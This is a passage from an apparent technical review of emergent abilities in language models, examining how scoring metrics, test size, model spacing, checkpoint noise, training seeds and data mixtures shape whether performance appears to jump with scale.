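|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 75% |
| Second | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 25% |

Even a perfect forecast of the average Brier score would leave a gap of 50 percentage points in accuracy here. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues similarly write that fluctuations on incorrect options don't average out. Random scatter does shrink in an average, but accuracy depends on whether any distractor gets a higher probability than the correct option on each question, and the distractors' average probability over a whole test doesn't show this.

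An average score can also stay flat while performance improves on some questions and worsens on others. Wu and Lo sorted MMLU's questions into ten groups by difficulty and scored them with a variant of the Brier score that uses only the correct option's share of the probability. On the hardest questions, performance first fell with scale and then rose. On the easiest, it rose, fell and then rose again. The early trends roughly cancelled, so the overall score barely moved until performance was improving on both groups.

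Wu and Lo found similar patterns on five BIG-Bench tasks with emergent abilities, but not on ARC, HellaSwag (a test of choosing sensible endings to short descriptions) or a third task, where performance improves steadily with scale. A weakness of the analysis is that they measured difficulty using the same small models whose trends they plotted. When models are close to guessing, some questions will look easy just because the models' guesses happened to favor the right answer.

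### The cost of leaving out the distractors

If the distractors cause the problem, an evaluator could ignore them and report the raw probability of the correct answer. Wu and Lo tried this by calculating their score without restricting it to the listed options. On two of three datasets, BIG-Bench's arithmetic and Persian question-answering tasks, the sharp rise disappeared and the trend became easier to forecast. But the new score was less closely related to accuracy. On the hardest questions of these two tasks, the models gave almost no probability to any of the options, so the score couldn't distinguish a model that was guessing from one that favored a distractor.

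Raw probability also depends on wording. A model may favour the correct answer but spread its probability over several phrasings, only one of which is listed. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out that showing the options in the prompt makes a model give more probability to their exact wording, but does not necessarily help it choose between them. The restriction to the listed options corrects for some of this, which is a good reason to keep it despite its effect on predictability.

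Ignoring the wrong options seems to work best for small models. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models on 25 text collections, at 14 sizes up to 1 billion parameters, to find which measure on a small model best predicts which of two collections will produce the more accurate model at the largest size. For most small models, the raw probability of the correct answer and the total probability of all the options, right and wrong, each did at least as well as any other measure.

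The second result seems odd because that total contains no information about which option is correct. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that it may reflect how much text about the subject the model was trained on. Over the last tenfold increase in compute before the target, accuracy and the measures that penalise probability on wrong options tended to overtake both. By then, the models presumably differed in how well they could tell the options apart, not just in their exposure to the subject.

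Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, also found that the advantage of the correct answer's probability over accuracy shrinks as models get larger. They judged metrics by whether scores rise steadily during training, are clearly above chance and rank models consistently from one checkpoint to the next. For 26 models with 2 billion parameters, the probability of the correct answer won 93% of its comparisons with other metrics, and accuracy won 6%. For three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the figures were 63% and 37%, and accuracy did better on steady improvement. The correct answer's share of the total probability given to the options, which they tested only in Norwegian, came between the two overall.

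Three larger models is a small sample, and Qian and colleagues treat the difference as suggestive. They also warn that a set-up can do well on all three criteria and still measure something narrow. In the two-option example, the raw probability of the correct answer doubled, which is the kind of steady progress that scores well on these criteria, even though the model switched from the right answer to the wrong one.

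## Test size, model spacing and the statistics of a jump

The formula p^L gives a model's true chance of a correct answer, which evaluators can't observe directly. They estimate it by counting correct answers to a limited number of questions, for the few model sizes available. Having too few questions or too few model sizes can make a gradual rise in accuracy look like a jump.

### Zero correct answers out of 200

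Suppose a model gets each token right 31% of the time. On five-token answers its exact-match accuracy is then about 0.3%. On a test of 200 questions, the chance that it gets all of them wrong is

$$0.997^{200} \approx 0.55$$

It therefore scores exactly zero more often than not, like a model that can't do the task at all. A model that scores 0 out of 200 could have a true accuracy as high as about 1.5%, because a model that good would still have a 5% chance of getting nothing right.

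A test's resolution is the smallest difference in performance it can detect. Schaeffer and colleagues set it at one divided by the number of questions.

| Questions | Resolution | Chance of no correct answers at 0.3% accuracy | Highest accuracy compatible with a score of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 94% | 13.9% |
| 200 | 0.5% | 55% | 1.5% |
| 2,000 | 0.05% | 0.2% | 0.15% |

Token edit distance needs far fewer questions than exact match. The 200 answers contain 1,000 tokens, and the model gets about 310 of them right, which is plenty for measuring per-token accuracy. Under exact match, the expected number of correct answers is 0.6. A partial-credit curve is therefore smoother partly because each question provides more data and partly because the formula is different.

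Multiple-choice tests have a different problem, because random guessing scores 25% on average when each question has four options. If a model can answer 5% of the questions and guesses the rest, its expected score is 28.75%. On a 200-question test, luck typically moves a score from guessing by about 3 percentage points in either direction, so this model's result is usually hard to distinguish from random guessing. An evaluator would need roughly 1,000 questions to have a good chance of telling the two apart.

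### More questions and a different axis

When Schaeffer and colleagues generated additional arithmetic problems, even the smallest of the four GPT-3 models scored above chance under exact match. So all four models had some of the ability, and it had seemed "not present in smaller models" partly because their correct answers were too rare to show up on a smaller test.

Berti and colleagues object to the way this result was plotted. The graphs that show the jump have a linear vertical axis, while those meant to show its disappearance have a logarithmic one. On a logarithmic axis, a rise from 10% to 100% takes up the same height as a rise from 0.1% to 1%. For answers of three to five tokens, accuracy still rose from below 10% to nearly 100% by the largest model, which Berti and colleagues still consider a jump. They also point out that Schaeffer and colleagues said their formula matched the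 data "qualitatively", without giving error bounds or a statistical test.

The objection is right about sharpness but not about unpredictability. Imagine four models, each ten times larger than the last, with accuracies of 0.08%, 0.8%, 8% and 80%. On a linear accuracy axis, the last step is much larger than the others. On a logarithmic one, the points form a straight line, so anyone who had measured the first three accurately could have guessed the fourth. The trend can't continue much further because accuracy can't exceed 100%. Extra test questions make the low accuracies measurable, and so make a forecast possible in principle, but the improvement is just as large for someone who wants correct sums.

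The four GPT-3 models aren't evenly spaced in size. The second and third are about four and five times larger than the models before them, but the fourth is 26 times larger than the third, so a big rise in score between those last two is less surprising than it looks.

### Sampling until the model succeeds

Extra questions are easy to generate for arithmetic and hard to write for most other tasks. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, instead asked the same questions many more times. Their method, PassUntil, samples answers to a question until r of them are correct, and then divides r by the total number of samples K:

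$$PU = \frac{r}{K}$$

A model that first succeeds on its 5,000th attempt at a question scores 0.0002 on it, while an ordinary test would almost always record a zero. Hu and colleagues set r to 1 or 2 and gave up after a large number of samples, such as 100,000.

Collecting r successes takes about r/p samples when the success rate is p, so two successes at a rate of 0.1% take 2,000 samples on average. Even for a task with only 20 questions, the cap allows two million samples per model.

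The estimates are also rougher than the word "infinite" suggests. PU is the maximum likelihood estimate of the success rate, but with so few successes it is too high on average, because an early success raises the estimate more than a late one lowers it. At a true rate of 1%, PU averages 4.7% when r is 1 and 1.9% when r is 2. The estimator (r − 1)/(K − 1) is unbiased when r is at least 2.

To find out whether such small success rates follow a trend, Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. If the loss falls with the same exponent at every token, the success rate should follow the curve that Schaeffer and colleagues derived for exact match:

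$$PU(N) \approx e^{-cN^{-\alpha}}$$

Plotting log(−log PU) against log N should then give a straight line. The plot was nearly straight for three tasks: HumanEval (writing short programs), Emoji Movie (naming the film that a row of emojis represents) and Date Understanding.

They then forecast the 2.4-billion-parameter model's scores from models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. For one forecast, they fitted a single curve to each task's average score. For the other, they fitted a curve to each question, and also used the loss on the reference answer for questions with too few successes.

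| Task (model series) | Measured score | Error of the single curve | Error of the question-by-question fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (first) | 5.99% | 9% | 0.05% |
| HumanEval (second) | 4.28% | 21% | 3% |
| Date Understanding (second) | 0.35% | 9% | 2% |
| Emoji Movie (second) | 0.26% | 9% | 19% |

The 0.05% error highlighted in the paper's abstract is the smallest of the four and is partly due to luck. Most of the forecasts are good, though, even though they are based on scores that an ordinary test might have recorded as zero. But they extrapolate only a short distance, to a model with 1.6 times as many parameters as the largest model in the fit, or about 2.6 times the training compute. That model's scores are still low, and none of the forecasts extends across the steep part of a curve.

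Very low success rates may also reflect lucky guesses rather than ability. Someone who picked a random day of the right year would answer a date question correctly 0.27% of the time, just below the 0.35% in the table. Hu and colleagues guarded against lucky hits on Emoji Movie by removing film titles that are common words, such as "it". They also restricted PassUntil to tasks where guessing scores close to zero, which rules out ordinary multiple-choice tests like MMLU.

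Hu and colleagues also tested eight BIG-Bench tasks in which a model has to pick up an unusual pattern from a few examples. On five, log(−log PU) fell faster and faster as the models grew instead of following a straight line, so performance improved more quickly than the formula predicts. They call this accelerated emergence. On the other three tasks, the smallest models had no successes even after 100,000 samples, so part of the curve is missing.

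Hu and colleagues also proved that a need for several correct steps can't cause this acceleration if each step follows the formula. The steps that improve fastest soon stop mattering, and the slowest one then holds back the whole answer, so improvement slows relative to the straight line. This makes it hard to explain every jump by multi-step answers. Hu and colleagues prefer the explanation that a network contains several circuits that can solve the task, and a better one takes over as the model grows. The evidence for this is thin. A curve with two circuits fitted better than one without, but it has twice as many adjustable numbers, and each task had only 20 questions. Hu and colleagues themselves call their test superficial.

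### The gaps between models

Even thorough sampling leaves gaps between model sizes. Suppose accuracy follows an S-shaped curve that climbs from 5% to 95% as the number of parameters grows tenfold. If each model is twice the size of the last, accuracy can rise by at most 42 percentage points from one model to the next. If each is eight times the size, it can rise by up to 87 points. According to *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Google's LaMDA models are spaced about a factor of two apart, and its PaLM models, at 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, about a factor of eight. The same underlying curve could therefore look gradual in LaMDA and abrupt in PaLM.

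Some critics conclude that emergence is an artefact of the gaps between model sizes. Nobody expects a model with 1,000,000 parameters to guess at random and one with 1,000,001 to get 90% right, so with enough models in between, every curve would be continuous. Wei accepts this in theory but thinks it misses the interesting part. Performance stays flat up to some size and then starts to rise, and extrapolating from the flat part doesn't predict the rise, however many models it includes. Wei says GPT-4's loss on some evaluations was predictable from models with less than a thousandth of its compute, while other behaviours aren't predictable even from models with half the compute.

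This is a good reply if the flat points really are flat. But a row of zeros on a 200-question test could hide a rise from 0.001% to 1%, and a forecaster who could see that rise could extrapolate from it. PassUntil was built to reveal such trends, and Hu and colleagues' forecasts extend over slightly more than the factor of two in compute that Wei mentions. Wei's reply is harder to answer on multiple-choice tests, where PassUntil doesn't apply and small models can stay close to 25% even with thousands of questions.

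There is a similar argument about the horizontal axis. Scaling curves usually use a logarithmic axis, which compresses large differences in model size and makes a rise look steeper. Wei replotted one of the 2022 curves on a linear axis and found the same spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters, though it was harder to read. Wei also argues that a logarithmic axis is the natural choice because developers increase model size by multiples.

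Whether an ability counts as emergent also depends on the smallest model in the plot. Models with one or two parameters fail at everything, so nearly every ability is emergent if the plot starts with small enough models. Wei mentions the linguist Tal Linzen's suggestion to specify a minimum size, which would at least exclude trivial cases.

### Scoring emergence in BIG-Bench

With hundreds of tasks to check, judging each curve by eye is slow and subjective. BIG-Bench's creators proposed a formula, which Schaeffer and colleagues used in their review of the benchmark. For models in order of size with scores y₁, y₂ and so on, the emergence score is

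$$E = \pm\,\frac{\max_i y_i - \min_i y_i}{\sqrt{\operatorname{median}_i\,(y_i - y_{i-1})^2}}$$

The sign is positive if the best score comes from a larger model than the worst one, and negative otherwise. The top of the fraction is the range of scores, and the bottom is the typical change in score between neighbouring models. The result is therefore high when scores stay flat across many models and then leap, and low when they climb in similar steps.

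By this measure, at most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence. Only 4 of the metrics had hand-labelled jumps, and over 92% of those jumps occurred under multiple-choice accuracy or exact match. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that a real change in the models should show up under all reasonable metrics.

The emergence score needs a cut-off, and any choice is arbitrary. Berti and colleagues report that Schaeffer and colleagues used 100, and they think scores between 20 and 100 could reasonably count as well. In their own example, four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. Most people would call the last step a jump, but dividing the range of 85 points by the median step of 10 gives an emergence score of only 8.5, which is below even 20.

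More basically, the emergence score depends on noise in the flat part of the curve. Suppose five models score 0, 1, 0, 1 and 80%. The typical step is 1, so the emergence score is 80. If a longer test measures the same models at 0, 0.1, 0, 0.1 and 80%, the emergence score is 800. The jump is the same size, but with a cut-off of 100, only the second test shows emergence. If most steps are zero, the formula divides by zero.

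The 92% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-Bench uses each metric. If the two metrics made up half of all the curves checked, a curve under one of them would be 11.5 times as likely to show a jump as a curve under another metric. At 80%, the factor would be 2.9, and at 92% there would be no difference. Schaeffer and colleagues don't give this share. They do note that BIG-Bench often scores the same task under several metrics, which makes the absence of jumps under the other metrics more informative, but a count of such tasks would have been better evidence.

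Schaeffer and colleagues also worry that people who search enough curves will find jumps by chance. They multiply BIG-Bench's tasks, of which there are at least 220, by about 40 metrics and 10 model families to get around a million combinations. The product is actually about 88,000, and even this assumes that every metric suits every task, which can't be true of a gender-bias score, for example.

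Test size matters more here than the number of combinations. On 20 four-option questions, a guesser has a 1.4% probability of getting at least half right, so a search through 1,000 such tests would turn up about 14 apparent successes. On 200 questions, that probability is practically zero. Chance could explain some of the smaller jumps on short tests, but not GPT-3's rise from 8% to 80% on 2,000 addition problems, where sampling error is below one percentage point for both scores.

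### Checkpoint noise and error bars

A longer test doesn't remove all the noise, because the model keeps changing slightly during training. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann et al., 2025) reports that accuracy on ARC Challenge varied over a range of 1.7 percentage points across the last 30 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model. The questions were the same each time, so the variation must come from the model. Near-ties between answer options probably contribute.

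Heineman and colleagues define a benchmark's noise as the standard deviation of the scores at the last few checkpoints, divided by their mean. Its signal is the gap between the best and worst scores in a group of models trained with similar compute, divided by the group's mean score. They compared the signal-to-noise ratio with how often a small model's results correctly predicted which of two training datasets would be better for a larger model. The ratio explained 63% of the variation in this accuracy between benchmarks, while signal or noise alone explained little. Checkpoint noise also correlated closely with the noise between training runs with different seeds, which takes much more compute to measure.

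More questions didn't always help. When Heineman and colleagues kept only 16 of MMLU's 57 subjects, its signal-to-noise ratio rose and its predictions about datasets became 2.6 percentage points more accurate. Bad questions may be part of the reason, since ten of the 20 subjects with the lowest ratios were also among the 20 in which at least 5% of the questions contain errors.

The metric made a larger difference. On Minerva MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the ratio was 1.9 for exact match and 88.6 for the negative log-likelihood of the correct answer per byte of text. A small model's exact-match score there is mostly noise, so a flat start to the curve is weak evidence about whether the model is improving.

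Noise in the larger model's score also limits how accurate a forecast can be. Heineman and colleagues argue that when a forecast's error is smaller than the score's variation between neighbouring checkpoints, part of its accuracy is luck. This is a reason to trust the 0.05% error on HumanEval less than the other three errors.

Papers about emergence often show curves without error bars, and the most common formula for them fails where they matter most. For a score p on n questions, the standard error is

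$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 0 correct out of 200, this formula gives an error of zero, which wrongly implies that the model can never succeed. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, which describes averages of many observations. In a position paper, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) advise against using it for language model evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points. An exact binomial calculation, like the one behind the limit of 1.5%, works for a test of any size.

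Comparing two neighbouring models question by question also helps to show whether they differ. Suppose one gets 60% of 200 questions right and the next larger one gets 66%. If the two scores are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is 4.8 points, so the improvement could easily be chance. But if there are only 20 questions where one model is right and the other wrong, and the larger model is right on 16 of them, the standard error is 2.2 points and the improvement is probably real.

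Neither calculation includes checkpoint noise. Heineman and colleagues found that some benchmarks, such as the yes-or-no test BoolQ, have little sampling error but produce scores that vary a lot between checkpoints. Averaging the scores of several checkpoints reduces this noise and requires no extra training.

### Thousands of models on a leaderboard

Most of the evidence for emergence comes from a few model families with a handful of sizes each, while public leaderboards cover many more models. Sun, Wang and Søgaard analysed one of these, the Open LLM Leaderboard, in *Comprehensive Reassessment of Large-Scale Evaluation Outcomes in LLMs* (2024). The leaderboard runs the same benchmarks on openly available models. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted a smooth curve of score against parameter count, allowing for differences between architectures. They saw no ability appear suddenly, but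 the curves became irregular among the larger models.

Sun and Wang published a larger version in 2025. As Berti and colleagues summarise it, the study covers 1,186 models on the original six benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones. None of the twelve curves showed the sharp transition described in the 2022 definition. Scores rose with model size until about 7 billion parameters on the easier benchmarks and about 84 billion on the harder ones. Beyond that, they became unpredictable or, on three of the harder benchmarks, fell. Sun and Wang call this pattern "gradual emergent abilities".

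There are many models, but they are unevenly distributed across sizes and architectures. In the 2024 data, a fifth of them have between 6.53 and 6.65 billion parameters, and another fifth are spread from 12.85 to 180 billion. More than half use the Llama architecture. Sun and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for the mix of architectures, but models that share an architecture often share a base model too, and related models provide less information than the same number of independent ones.

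The method also favours smooth results because it fits smooth curves to the data. Most of the six benchmarks are multiple-choice, so a very small model's respectable score may come from guessing and doesn't show that the ability is already there. On MMLU, Sun and colleagues found no increase until about 1.3 billion parameters, which looks a lot like the flat start they say is missing.

Some leaderboard scores don't measure ability. In data that *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) collected from the leaderboard's second version, Qwen2-72B-Instruct scores 38% on hard mathematics problems. Its successor, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, has the same number of parameters, more training data and a higher rating from human users, yet it scores 1%. The most likely explanation is that the scoring program couldn't find its answers. Adjusting scores can also affect the correlations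 between benchmarks, which *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found to differ before and after the leaderboard's correction for random guessing.

Leaderboard data couldn't rule out jumps even if the scores had no measurement error. Leaderboards compare different models at one time, and two models with 7 billion parameters may have had very different amounts of training data, so parameter count alone is a poor measure of scale. More importantly, an average over model families can be smooth when no single family is. Children have growth spurts at different ages, so average height rises more gently with age than any one child's height does. Similarly, if ten model families each jump from 25% to 75% at a different size, their average climbs in ten steps of 5 points. To see whether a family jumps, researchers need many closely spaced models that differ only in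 scale.

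## Jumps that remain under continuous metrics

In several studies, performance jumps even when measured with a continuous metric on a long test, so hard metrics and short tests don't cause every jump. The oldest evidence comes from the appendix to the 2022 survey of emergent abilities.

### An elbow in the loss

Wei and colleagues found that loss fell on six BIG-Bench tasks, which people usually cite as evidence of hidden progress. Three of the results complicate that interpretation. On the tasks that require the model to write an answer (arithmetic, transliteration from the phonetic alphabet, and unscrambling words), the error rate was nearly 100% for LaMDA models with up to about 27 billion parameters. The loss curve also had an "elbow" at the scale where the error rate finally dropped.

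The p^L argument does not easily explain the elbow, because it assumes that loss falls as a power law. A power law falls fastest at the start and then levels off when plotted against the logarithm of scale, and it is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Neither curve bends downwards late, so an elbow suggests that the models began to improve faster at the task itself. However, LaMDA has few model sizes in the relevant range, Wei and colleagues identified the elbow by eye, and it is a bend in the curve rather than a step.

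On the other three tasks, which are multiple-choice, the average log-probabilities of the correct and incorrect options rose together and separated only at the scale where accuracy rose. Both averages can rise, even though the options' probabilities add up to one, if larger models give less extreme probabilities. Suppose a model answering two-option questions gives 0.99 to one option at random and 0.01 to the other. The average log-probability is then −2.31 for both correct and incorrect options. If a larger model gives 0.5 to each option, both averages rise to −0.69, although it is no better at identifying the correct option. Some of the early fall in the loss on these tasks may therefore come from a fall in overconfidence.

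Wei and colleagues also rescored three writing tasks with every metric that BIG-Bench provides for them. These include BLEU and ROUGE, which count words and phrases shared with a reference answer, and BLEURT, a trained model that rates similarity. All these metrics give partial credit, and the jump appeared under each one. They concluded that exact match does not fully explain the jump. That conclusion is fair, but the evidence is weaker than it seems because the metrics all score the finished output, which can change abruptly when two tokens swap places in the model's ranking. BLEU and BLEURT are also only rough guides to whether an answer is right.

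### A threshold in the training loss

A better test needs more models, trained in a similar way, and a metric that uses the probabilities themselves. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) came close to such a test in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens and tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens, giving about 60 to 70 data points per model. They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch. All the models used the same English and Chinese corpus, tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and basic architecture.

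Du and colleagues plotted scores against pre-training loss instead of model size or compute. On each of twelve datasets, models with the same loss scored about the same, whatever their size. On eight datasets, scores improved from the start. The other four were MMLU, the Chinese exam benchmark C-Eval, the maths word problems of GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On these, every model stayed at chance until its loss had fallen to about 2.2, and then scores began to climb.

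Test size can't explain the flat part of the MMLU curve. Du and colleagues used 14,042 questions, so a score near 25% has a standard error below 0.4 percentage points, and even a model 1.5 points above chance would have been distinguishable from chance.

A threshold in the loss also implies a threshold in model size. With the amount of training data fixed, the loss follows a power law with a floor L_∞, and it reaches a threshold η at the size

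$$N^{*} = N_0\,(\eta - L_{\infty})^{-1/\alpha}$$

where N₀ and α are fitted constants. More or better data lowers the loss at every size, so a smaller model can cross the threshold. This would explain why the scale at which an ability appears differs so much between model families. For example, Meta's LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters beat the much larger GPT-3 on MMLU, and it took less compute to train.

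Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. The probability of the correct option stayed flat until the loss reached the threshold, as accuracy did. The Brier score result was less clear because the score was already improving before the threshold, but they argue that this early improvement doesn't reflect skill.

A model that gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 has a Brier score of

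$$(0.25 - 1)^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2 = 0.75$$

on every question, whatever the answer is. A model that always gives option A a probability of 1 scores 0 when A is correct and 2 when it isn't. If the four letters are correct equally often, this averages 1.5. In general, a model that ignores the question and always gives the options the probabilities q₁ to q₄ has an average Brier score of

$$\frac{1}{2} + \sum_{j=1}^{4} q_j^2$$

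which is lowest when all four are equal. A model can therefore halve its Brier score, from 1.5 to 0.75, just by losing its preference for one letter.

| What the model does | Average Brier score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives A a probability of 1 | 1.50 | 25% |
| Always gives A 0.7 and the others 0.1 each | 1.02 | 25% |
| Always gives each option 0.25 | 0.75 | 25% |
| Gives one option a probability of 1 and is right half the time | 1.00 | 50% |

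The same argument applies to the LaMDA curves, where Schaeffer and colleagues found that jumps disappeared under the Brier score. Du and colleagues suspect that those scores had been divided by the number of options. If so, uniform guessing would score 0.25 on the two tasks with two options, 0.19 on the one with four and 0.16 on the one with five, and only the largest LaMDA model did better. The smooth part of the curves would then show models approaching the score of uniform guessing. This objection depends on a guess about how the scores were normalised, but it is a serious challenge to the best-known multiple-choice evidence against emergence.

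Du and colleagues go too far when they say that no improvement should count while the score is above 0.75. The model in the last row of the table often answers correctly, but it is so overconfident that it scores worse than random guessing. On MMLU this hardly matters, since accuracy was also at chance (25%).

Other limits matter more. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the loss depends on the corpus and on how the tokenizer splits the text, so the 2.2 threshold doesn't carry over to a model trained on other data. The four datasets with a threshold cover only two kinds of test, exams and maths problems, each in two languages. Only the exams have results under continuous metrics, and both require a letter as the answer, so the flat stretch may partly reflect trouble with the answer format. Finally, the curve bends at the threshold but then climbs gradually, whereas scores in the 2022 examples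 seemed to jump. Such an ability is still absent at first and present later, and extrapolating from the flat part of the curve would miss it.

### Same recipe, different outcomes

Most scaling curves have one training run per model size. If runs of the same size can turn out very differently, a jump may depend on which run the researchers got. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026, first posted in 2025) tested this by training hundreds of small transformers that differed only in their seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training.

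In their main experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds for each model size. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, with some runs mostly right and others mostly wrong. As model size increased, the most common result jumped from failure to success. The share of runs with more than 20% accuracy mostly rose gradually, as did the average accuracy of those runs. On a second task, counting from one number to another, they could pick one seed whose scaling curve jumped and another whose curve was nearly straight.

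This can produce a jump in an ordinary scaling curve, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model family has five sizes, the chance of a successful run rises with size from 10% to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and each run scores either 0 or 90%. The average over many seeds climbs in equal steps, from 9% to 81%. But a team that trains one model per size has a 57% chance of seeing a single jump from 0 to 90%, which could come at any size after the first. Most other teams would see scores rise and then fall. The jump is real in the sense that each model either has the ability or lacks it, but there is no particular size at which the ability emerges.

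To check whether exact match had created the clusters, Zhao and colleagues averaged the highest token loss in each correct answer over the test. The two clusters remained under this continuous metric. Someone who agrees with Schaeffer and colleagues might object that it still scores each answer by its worst token, much as exact match does. Zhao and colleagues chose it because errors are rare, so an average over all tokens would hide them. That is reasonable for long sums, where one wrong digit makes the result wrong, but it means the check isn't neutral between the two sides.

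Some changes were abrupt. No run succeeded at the smallest sizes, but a cluster of good runs appeared at three layers in one series and at two attention heads per layer in the other. On the counting task, single-layer models failed on long sequences however wide they were, even though they were almost perfect on lengths they had trained on. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as a minimum capacity for the task. This minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so someone with only one run per size would probably overestimate it.

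Training a large model 200 times is too expensive, so the MMLU experiment started from the pretrained Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters. Its last attention layer and output layer were given new random weights, and it was trained further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. This was repeated with 80 seeds for each mixture. With 5% MMLU questions, most runs scored near zero, which is below random guessing. With 10%, one cluster of runs stayed near zero and another scored 25% or more. When MMLU questions made up more than 20% of the mixture, all runs scored around 25% or higher. In the 10% mixture, the loss on MMLU questions also formed clusters, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single peak (p < 0.001). The ordinary training loss had only one peak, so it could not be used to tell which runs had failed.

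This is weaker evidence about knowledge than about format, because a run that scores near 0% on four-option questions isn't producing valid answers, and a run counts as successful even if it scores no better than guessing. Giving the last layers of a trained model new weights also only roughly approximates a new training run. Nobody has trained enough frontier models from scratch to find out whether their abilities cluster like this.

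A grammar experiment shows that clusters of runs can reflect different learned rules. Small models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fit two rules: move the first auxiliary verb, or move the main one. The rules give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where only the second produces a proper English question. With three layers, the runs centred on about 70% accuracy on such sentences, which means the models followed neither rule consistently. With six layers, most runs scored 100% because they had learned to move the main auxiliary, and some scored 0% because they had learned to move the first. Averaging the six-layer scores would hide this difference.

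### Facts that become worth learning together

The mixture of training data can also cause a jump. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu et al., 2025) demonstrates this with invented biographies, each giving a person's birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer. The researchers mixed 320,000 of them into ordinary web text and trained models with 14 to 410 million parameters on 32 billion tokens. In each mixture, the smallest models remembered almost nothing, but accuracy quickly rose above 60% past a certain model size. That size was smaller when biographies made up a larger share of the mixture.

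The share of biographies in the training text had a similar effect. Gu and colleagues trained 70-million-parameter models with three seeds for each share:

| Share of biographies | Average accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4% | 0.0 |
| 25% | 0.8% | 0.0 |
| 30% | 7.3% | 2.8 |
| 35% | 27.5% | 2.8 |
| 40% | 40.4% | 3.1 |
| 45% | 58.1% | 3.1 |

The accuracy of 0.4% is what random guessing would give. More training didn't help below the threshold. At a share of 20%, the model's accuracy was still near zero after 512 billion tokens, when it had trained on each biography about 3,000 times.

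Accuracy here means exact match, but Gu and colleagues also found the transitions in the validation loss, the loss on text held back from training. Hard scoring therefore can't be the whole cause. The three seeds agree well and show no sign of the clusters that Zhao and colleagues found, though three runs are too few to rule them out. In the table, accuracy climbs over several steps, so the jump is sudden only relative to the completely flat stretch before it.

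Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by competition for space in the network. A model can store only so much, and training favours whatever reduces the total loss most. Write r for the share of biographies, p for how often each fact comes up within them, and M for the model's capacity. One more unit of capacity spent on biographies reduces the loss by rp. If the loss on web text follows a power law with exponent α and constant A, one more unit spent on web text reduces the total loss by

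$$(1-r)\,A\,\alpha\,M^{-\alpha-1}$$

In a small model this second quantity is larger, so all the capacity goes to web text. As the model grows, web text offers less and less for each extra unit, until the biographies become the better use of capacity. Setting the two equal gives the size at which this happens:

$$M_{\text{thres}} = \left(\frac{(1-r)\,A\,\alpha}{r\,p}\right)^{1/(\alpha+1)}$$

Every fact in the biographies comes up equally often, so they all become worth learning at the same point.

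This account implies, counterintuitively, that removing some biographies while keeping their share of the text constant should improve accuracy, because each remaining one appears more often. Gu and colleagues confirmed this. When biographies made up 20% of the text, a model with 410 million parameters had an accuracy of 0.4% with 1.28 million biographies, 1.2% with 800,000, and 39.8% with 720,000.

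The threshold is also predictable. The formula implies that the lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact falls with model size as a power law with exponent α + 1. Gu and colleagues fitted α to the loss on web text and got a predicted exponent of 1.28, while the measured exponent was 1.15. A rise can therefore be sharp under a continuous metric even though its position is predictable from a smooth loss. A forecaster would still have to know what is in the training data and how often it appears, because testing small models on the biographies would not show that a rise was coming.

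Real text is less uniform than invented biographies. Gu and colleagues expect individual facts to have their own thresholds, spread over many model sizes, so a mixed collection like Wikipedia may show no visible jump. That would fit the smooth curves on benchmarks that cover many topics.

### Progress inside the network

In all these cases, a measure of the model's output stays flat and then moves, but the network itself may have been changing all along. The clearest demonstration comes from *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, in which Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of small networks on a task called sparse parity. The input is a random string of, say, 50 bits, and the answer depends on whether the number of ones among three particular bits is odd or even. The network has to work out from examples which three bits matter.

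A network that has identified only two of the three bits that determine the parity still can't do better than chance, because the third bit flips the answer half the time. This partial progress doesn't show up in any metric on the output, whether accuracy or a continuous one. In training, both loss and error typically stayed at chance for a long time and then fell quickly.

Barak and colleagues' mathematical analysis shows that each training step slightly strengthens the network's response to the relevant bits. For one idealised network, they proved that the error stays at 49% or higher for nearly all of training, even though the network is making steady progress. Their experiments also gave evidence against the idea that the networks find the right bits by random search. A random search would sometimes succeed almost immediately, but none of a million runs did. How long a run took also depended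 heavily on the network's starting weights and much less on the random examples it saw.

Grokking is a similar case, and here researchers have worked out what the network is building. A network that groks first memorises its training examples and only much later, and abruptly, succeeds on new ones. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, where sums wrap around to zero at 113 as hours do on a clock at 12, using 30% of all pairs of numbers as training data. Training accuracy soon reached 100%, while test accuracy stayed low and test loss high. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, test accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

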